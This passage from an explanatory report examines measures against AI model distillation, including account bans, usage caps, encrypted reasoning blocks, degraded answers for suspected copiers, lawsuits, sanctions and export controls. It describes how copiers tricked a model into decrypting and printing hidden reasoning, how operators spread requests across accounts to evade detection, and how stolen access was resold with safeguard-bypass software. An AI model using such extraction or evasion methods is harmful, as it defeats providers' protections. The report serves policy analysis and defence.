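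How quickly a provider closes fraudulent accounts matters more than how many it closes. If an account costs $10 to set up and carries $1,000 worth of requests before the provider closes it, the setup adds 1% to the operator's costs. If the provider closes it after $50 worth, the setup adds 20%. A provider would tell outsiders more by publishing how much banned accounts had used than by publishing how many it had banned.

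Providers can also limit how much each account or API key may use, but a limit strict enough to slow copying substantially can also block ordinary work. Anthropic's February figures of 16 million exchanges across 24,000 accounts come to about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. At 2,000 tokens per exchange, each account collected about 1.3 million tokens. With a limit of a million tokens a day, the whole collection could have finished on the second day. A limit of 10,000 a day would have stretched it to more than four months but made Claude useless for most programming.

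Providers therefore look for suspicious patterns as well as volume. The September advisory recommended watching for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, and for new accounts that immediately use the maximum, according to AFCEA, a professional association for defence communications. An operator can respond by starting slowly and spreading requests across more accounts, which takes time and money.

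*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes tougher measures that Anthropic reported in October. The company uses a two-stage system to detect bulk extraction of capabilities. It then gradually lowers a suspect's quota, bans accounts, and charges for some malicious requests even when they return nothing usable. Anthropic acknowledged that these measures reduced its revenue, took engineering time, and could disrupt legitimate customers.

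### Hiding the reasoning

Reasoning traces are very good training material, so hiding them protects the most valuable part of a model's output. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains how copiers got around this and what the company changed.

Claude's API sends each reasoning trace to the customer in encrypted form, as a "thinking block". In a long conversation, the customer's software sends the blocks back with the earlier messages so Claude can continue its earlier reasoning. A copier could rewrite those messages and get Claude to decrypt and print a block. The API now checks that a block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If any of these have changed, the customer gets an error, or can choose to have the block removed.

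On some models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it. This stops a copier whose account is banned from continuing its saved conversations on a new one. Anthropic also restricts moving reasoning from an advanced model to a weaker one with fewer safeguards, a route similar to the one Xint found at OpenAI.

Zhou reports Anthropic's claim that its measures together cut the number of extractable reasoning tokens by 90% to 99%. No outsider has confirmed this, and a 90% cut leaves ten times as many extractable tokens as a 99% cut. The figure covers only reasoning. A copier can still collect finished answers, ask Claude to reconstruct how it might have reached them, or switch to an open-weight model as the teacher.

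The check applies to all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four other models, including Claude Opus 5.5, it applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. This gives merchants a reason to charge more for older accounts.

Some developers' software edits a conversation as it goes, for example by condensing old messages or changing the available tools. These developers have to either rewrite that software or drop the blocks and pay for Claude to redo more of its thinking.

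### Worse answers for suspected copiers

The agencies also suggested that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers to make what they extract less useful. According to The Next Web, providers would not tell the suspects but would inform legitimate researchers.

A small experiment suggests that changing a model's outputs can make it harder to copy. In *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), Savani, Trockman and colleagues changed a model's word choices so that a student model trained on its reasoning learned much less, while the original model's answers stayed mostly accurate. Stronger changes give more protection but make the answers less accurate.

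Copiers can respond by running every piece of code before training on it, which will filter out much of the bad code. They can also send the same questions through a second account and compare the results. The advisory reported that the six companies were already testing for degraded answers.

The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Zhou reports that Anthropic puts its detection system's false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applied to accounts, a provider with ten million honest customers could wrongly suspect up to 10,000 of them. Even a correct suspicion could harm bystanders, since a transfer station's account may serve a hundred programmers, who would all receive the altered code.

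Anthropic had already tried something similar in June 2026, when it released Fable 5 with hidden safeguards against some requests related to developing frontier language models. WinBuzzer (2026) describes the targets as suspected distillation. Anthropic soon apologised and began visibly sending flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

Anthropic explained, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, whereas the company could aim a hidden one more narrowly and release it sooner with few false positives. It called hiding the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff". Three months later, the agencies recommended the kind of secrecy that Anthropic had just abandoned. A visible safeguard seems better for most customers, because someone who sees a refusal can appeal or go elsewhere.

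### Sharing information between companies

A copier blocked by one provider can move to another, so providers benefit from knowing what the others have seen. A shared warning might include a payment card, a group of internet addresses or a prompt that thousands of accounts have sent. *NSA, FBI & CISA Issue Advisory on China-Based AI Distillation Campaigns* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the agencies wanted model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators to take part in this sharing. According to Axios, the White House had promised in April to share its own intelligence on the copiers' tactics.

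Anthropic publishes some of its findings in the hope that other developers will recognise similar patterns, according to its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026). Sharing has probably improved attribution, since other companies confirmed some of the findings Anthropic published in February. It is harder to tell whether sharing has reduced copying.

Anthropic warned in October that if only some providers strengthened their defences, copiers would move to the rest. Copiers can also learn what to change from published signs of abuse. A customer wrongly flagged by one provider could lose access to all of them without knowing which company made the mistake. Competitors that agree on which customers to refuse may also face antitrust problems.

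### Suing sellers of stolen access

In the best-known civil case, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024, alleging that they had stolen customers' API keys for its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft said they sold the stolen access with software for bypassing the safeguards, and that buyers made harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

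The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 the company, which calls the network Storm-2139, named four alleged members in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also traced two people to Illinois and Florida but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations. After the seizure, members blamed each other in their chat channels, and some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers.

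The results Microsoft publicised were the seizure, the names and the disruption of the network. A civil court can't imprison anyone, and a defendant in Iran can ignore its orders, though Microsoft said it was preparing criminal referrals. The wider trade either recovered or was never affected, judging by the discounts of up to 97% that Google found in September 2026. Still, a case like this places almost no burden on honest customers.

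### Does collecting answers break the law?

American computer-crime law forbids unauthorised access, which clearly covers using a stolen key. It is less clear whether the law covers someone who opens an account under a false name and then asks ordinary questions. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people don't commit the crime of exceeding their authorised access merely by misusing information they are allowed to see. A prosecutor could argue that access gained under a false name was never authorised, or charge the person with fraud.

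Trade-secret law bars people from using improper means to take information that its owner keeps secret. Federal law counts misrepresentation as improper but reverse engineering as proper, and someone who uses fake accounts to copy a model is arguably doing both. The model's answers are also hard to call secret, since any customer could have asked for them.

The closest precedent may be *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a dispute over insurance quotes. Anyone could look up a quote on a website, but an appeals court held that using a program to copy a huge number of them could still be improper. An AI company could make the same argument against someone who copied millions of its model's answers. If it won, researchers who test closed models in bulk might have reason to worry about being sued too.

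Copyright is less useful, because American law requires a human author. A breach of the terms of service is easier to show, but the provider would have to prove who was behind the proxies and then collect damages from a company in China.

### Sanctions and bills

The main bill on distillation, Bill Huizenga's H.R. 8283, would have the government identify entities in China and Russia that copy American models by improper means. According to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026), the government would then consider sanctioning them under emergency economic powers or adding them to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to them.

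The House Foreign Affairs Committee backed the bill unanimously in April 2026, the same week as the White House memo (Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Administration Vows Crackdown on Chinese Companies 'Exploiting' AI Models*). In June, Huizenga drafted an amendment (House Rules Committee, 2026) whose definition covers any foreign entity that attempts a "model extraction attack", so a developer in France or Canada could qualify. The definition excludes "authorized" training practices, which seems to give the model's owner a large say in what counts as an attack.

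An act that took effect in January 2023 already lets the president sanction foreigners for significant theft of American trade secrets. Whether it covers taking a model's answers depends on whether those answers are trade secrets.

The case of Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, provides some evidence of what the Entity List achieves. The company has been on the list since January 2025, yet the agencies included it among the six accused companies, and it went on to release GLM-5.3. The listing may have made chips harder to get, but it didn't keep the company away from American models.

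Stronger sanctions could make it illegal for Americans to deal with the companies whose models they use. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens American customers sent through OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*).

Other measures restrict the use of Chinese models rather than the copying of American ones. A proposed defence bill would also cover models "substantially derived" from Chinese ones, including by distillation. Contractors might struggle to comply, because there is no reliable way to find out which models a given model was distilled from.

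| Measure | What it does or would do | Latest public step known by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8283 | Identifies copiers and considers sanctions | Approved by a House committee, April 2026 |
| Entity listing for distillation | Restricts exports to the copier | None by mid-October, according to Zhou |
| China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) | Bars federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them | Introduced 1 October 2026 |
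| Section 1651 of the Senate's 2027 defence bill | Bars the Defense Department from using listed Chinese models and their derivatives | Proposal, as of mid-October |
| DeepSeek ban | Excludes DeepSeek from federal civilian systems | Order made public in October 2026 |
| Rule on remote access to chips | Stops Chinese AI companies from renting advanced American chips abroad | Interim final rule, 16 November 2026 |

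### Export controls on weights

The United States first tried to control the export of model weights in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule. The rule covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California later used in SB 53. Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights to most of the world, with exceptions for trusted companies from the United States and 18 close allies. The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, so it would have stopped covering older closed models as open-weight models improved.

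On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it and told officials not to enforce it. The administration argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with friendly countries. In April, the House China committee had still been asking for new restrictions on exporting models to China, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

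In 2026 the government imposed controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, then lifted them after the company added more safeguards, according to a video caption in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026). The caption doesn't give the reason for the controls or specify whether they applied to the weights, foreign customers' access, or both. The condition for lifting them suggests that officials were worried about what users might do with the models, because extra refusals and filters would not stop someone from stealing the weights.

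Export rules mainly bind companies that ask permission, and those companies pay for the paperwork. Under the diffusion rule, a developer would have had to apply for a licence to put its weights on a server in India, but a spy could copy the file without applying. Resellers don't move the weights, so controls on exporting weights don't address resale. Controls can still help because they give prosecutors another charge to bring against a thief they catch, and the diffusion rule also set security conditions for storing some weights abroad.

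The November rule on chips goes further than earlier controls by covering remote use. It does not cover model weights, but it may hinder copying indirectly, since a company that has collected answers from a rival's model still needs chips to train on them. In the House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar claimed that China had exploited the lack of controls on remote use for years.

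### What the House committees recommended

The November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee contains 12 recommendations under five headings. Two of the headings, "Share Threat Information and Strengthen Defenses" and "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction", deal with copying. The first takes up about five pages and the second about one. Threat sharing builds on work the agencies and companies had already started, but the case of Z.AI is a reason to doubt that another blacklisting would deter a company that expects to gain from copying.

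A more specific proposal for penalties had come out in April. The Edge Singapore describes a call, evidently from the House China committee, for the Commerce Department to consider adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List.

Many of the other recommendations concern American buyers. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the committees want to keep Chinese models out of federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure, and to stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they also propose listing the AI components in a product. These steps could reduce a copier's revenue in the United States, but they would not limit how much it can learn from an American model.

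### The case against tighter restrictions

The committees also proposed giving American open-weight developers "lawful access" to frontier models for training. Uren welcomes the proposal as an acknowledgement that holding back China's AI companies has not worked as hoped. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, so buyers will keep choosing Chinese models unless they have a good alternative. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic to hate the idea of a legal framework for distillation.

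Defenders of open research can cite the proposal. If American developers need frontier models' answers to compete, then distillation is a useful method, and the dispute is over who has permission to use it. Rules that treated all bulk collection as theft would also apply to academics and small American companies. Supporters of restrictions can reply that licences solve this problem and that using fake accounts is wrong whatever the technique. That reply is fair, but licences help researchers only if the owners of closed models grant them on reasonable terms.

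Chinese officials reject the accusations. In April 2026 foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called them groundless and urged the United States to "stop suppressing China's technological development". In September China's commerce ministry argued that the claims had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet. The legal argument has some force, because the American agencies agree that the technique is legitimate and the law on model outputs is unsettled. The factual denial is much weaker, because it doesn't address the fake accounts.

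Qian objects that blocks rarely stop determined users and instead create profitable markets for people who can get around them. China's internet censorship created a thriving trade in VPNs, which disguise a user's location, and demands for identification led to a trade in false identities. She adds that a terrorist could plausibly use the same routes as a programmer in Shanghai. If so, the block also makes dangerous users harder to find by mixing them with thousands of harmless ones.

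Qian's argument explains why the stations exist better than why they are so cheap. Blocking access should raise prices, yet Chinese customers pay far less than the official price. She thinks operators can offer the lowest prices only by selling customers' logs, though she treats such sales as unverified. Free credits and shared subscriptions also lower prices. Anthropic and the cloud companies could limit both without checking passports, by giving less credit to unproven accounts and capping usage on flat-rate subscriptions, but some honest start-ups would then get less credit and some heavy users would reach the cap.

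Selling Claude legally in China would take away many of the stations' ordinary customers and make the remaining traffic easier to examine. But it would also let the companies that Anthropic accuses of copying buy as much access as they could afford.
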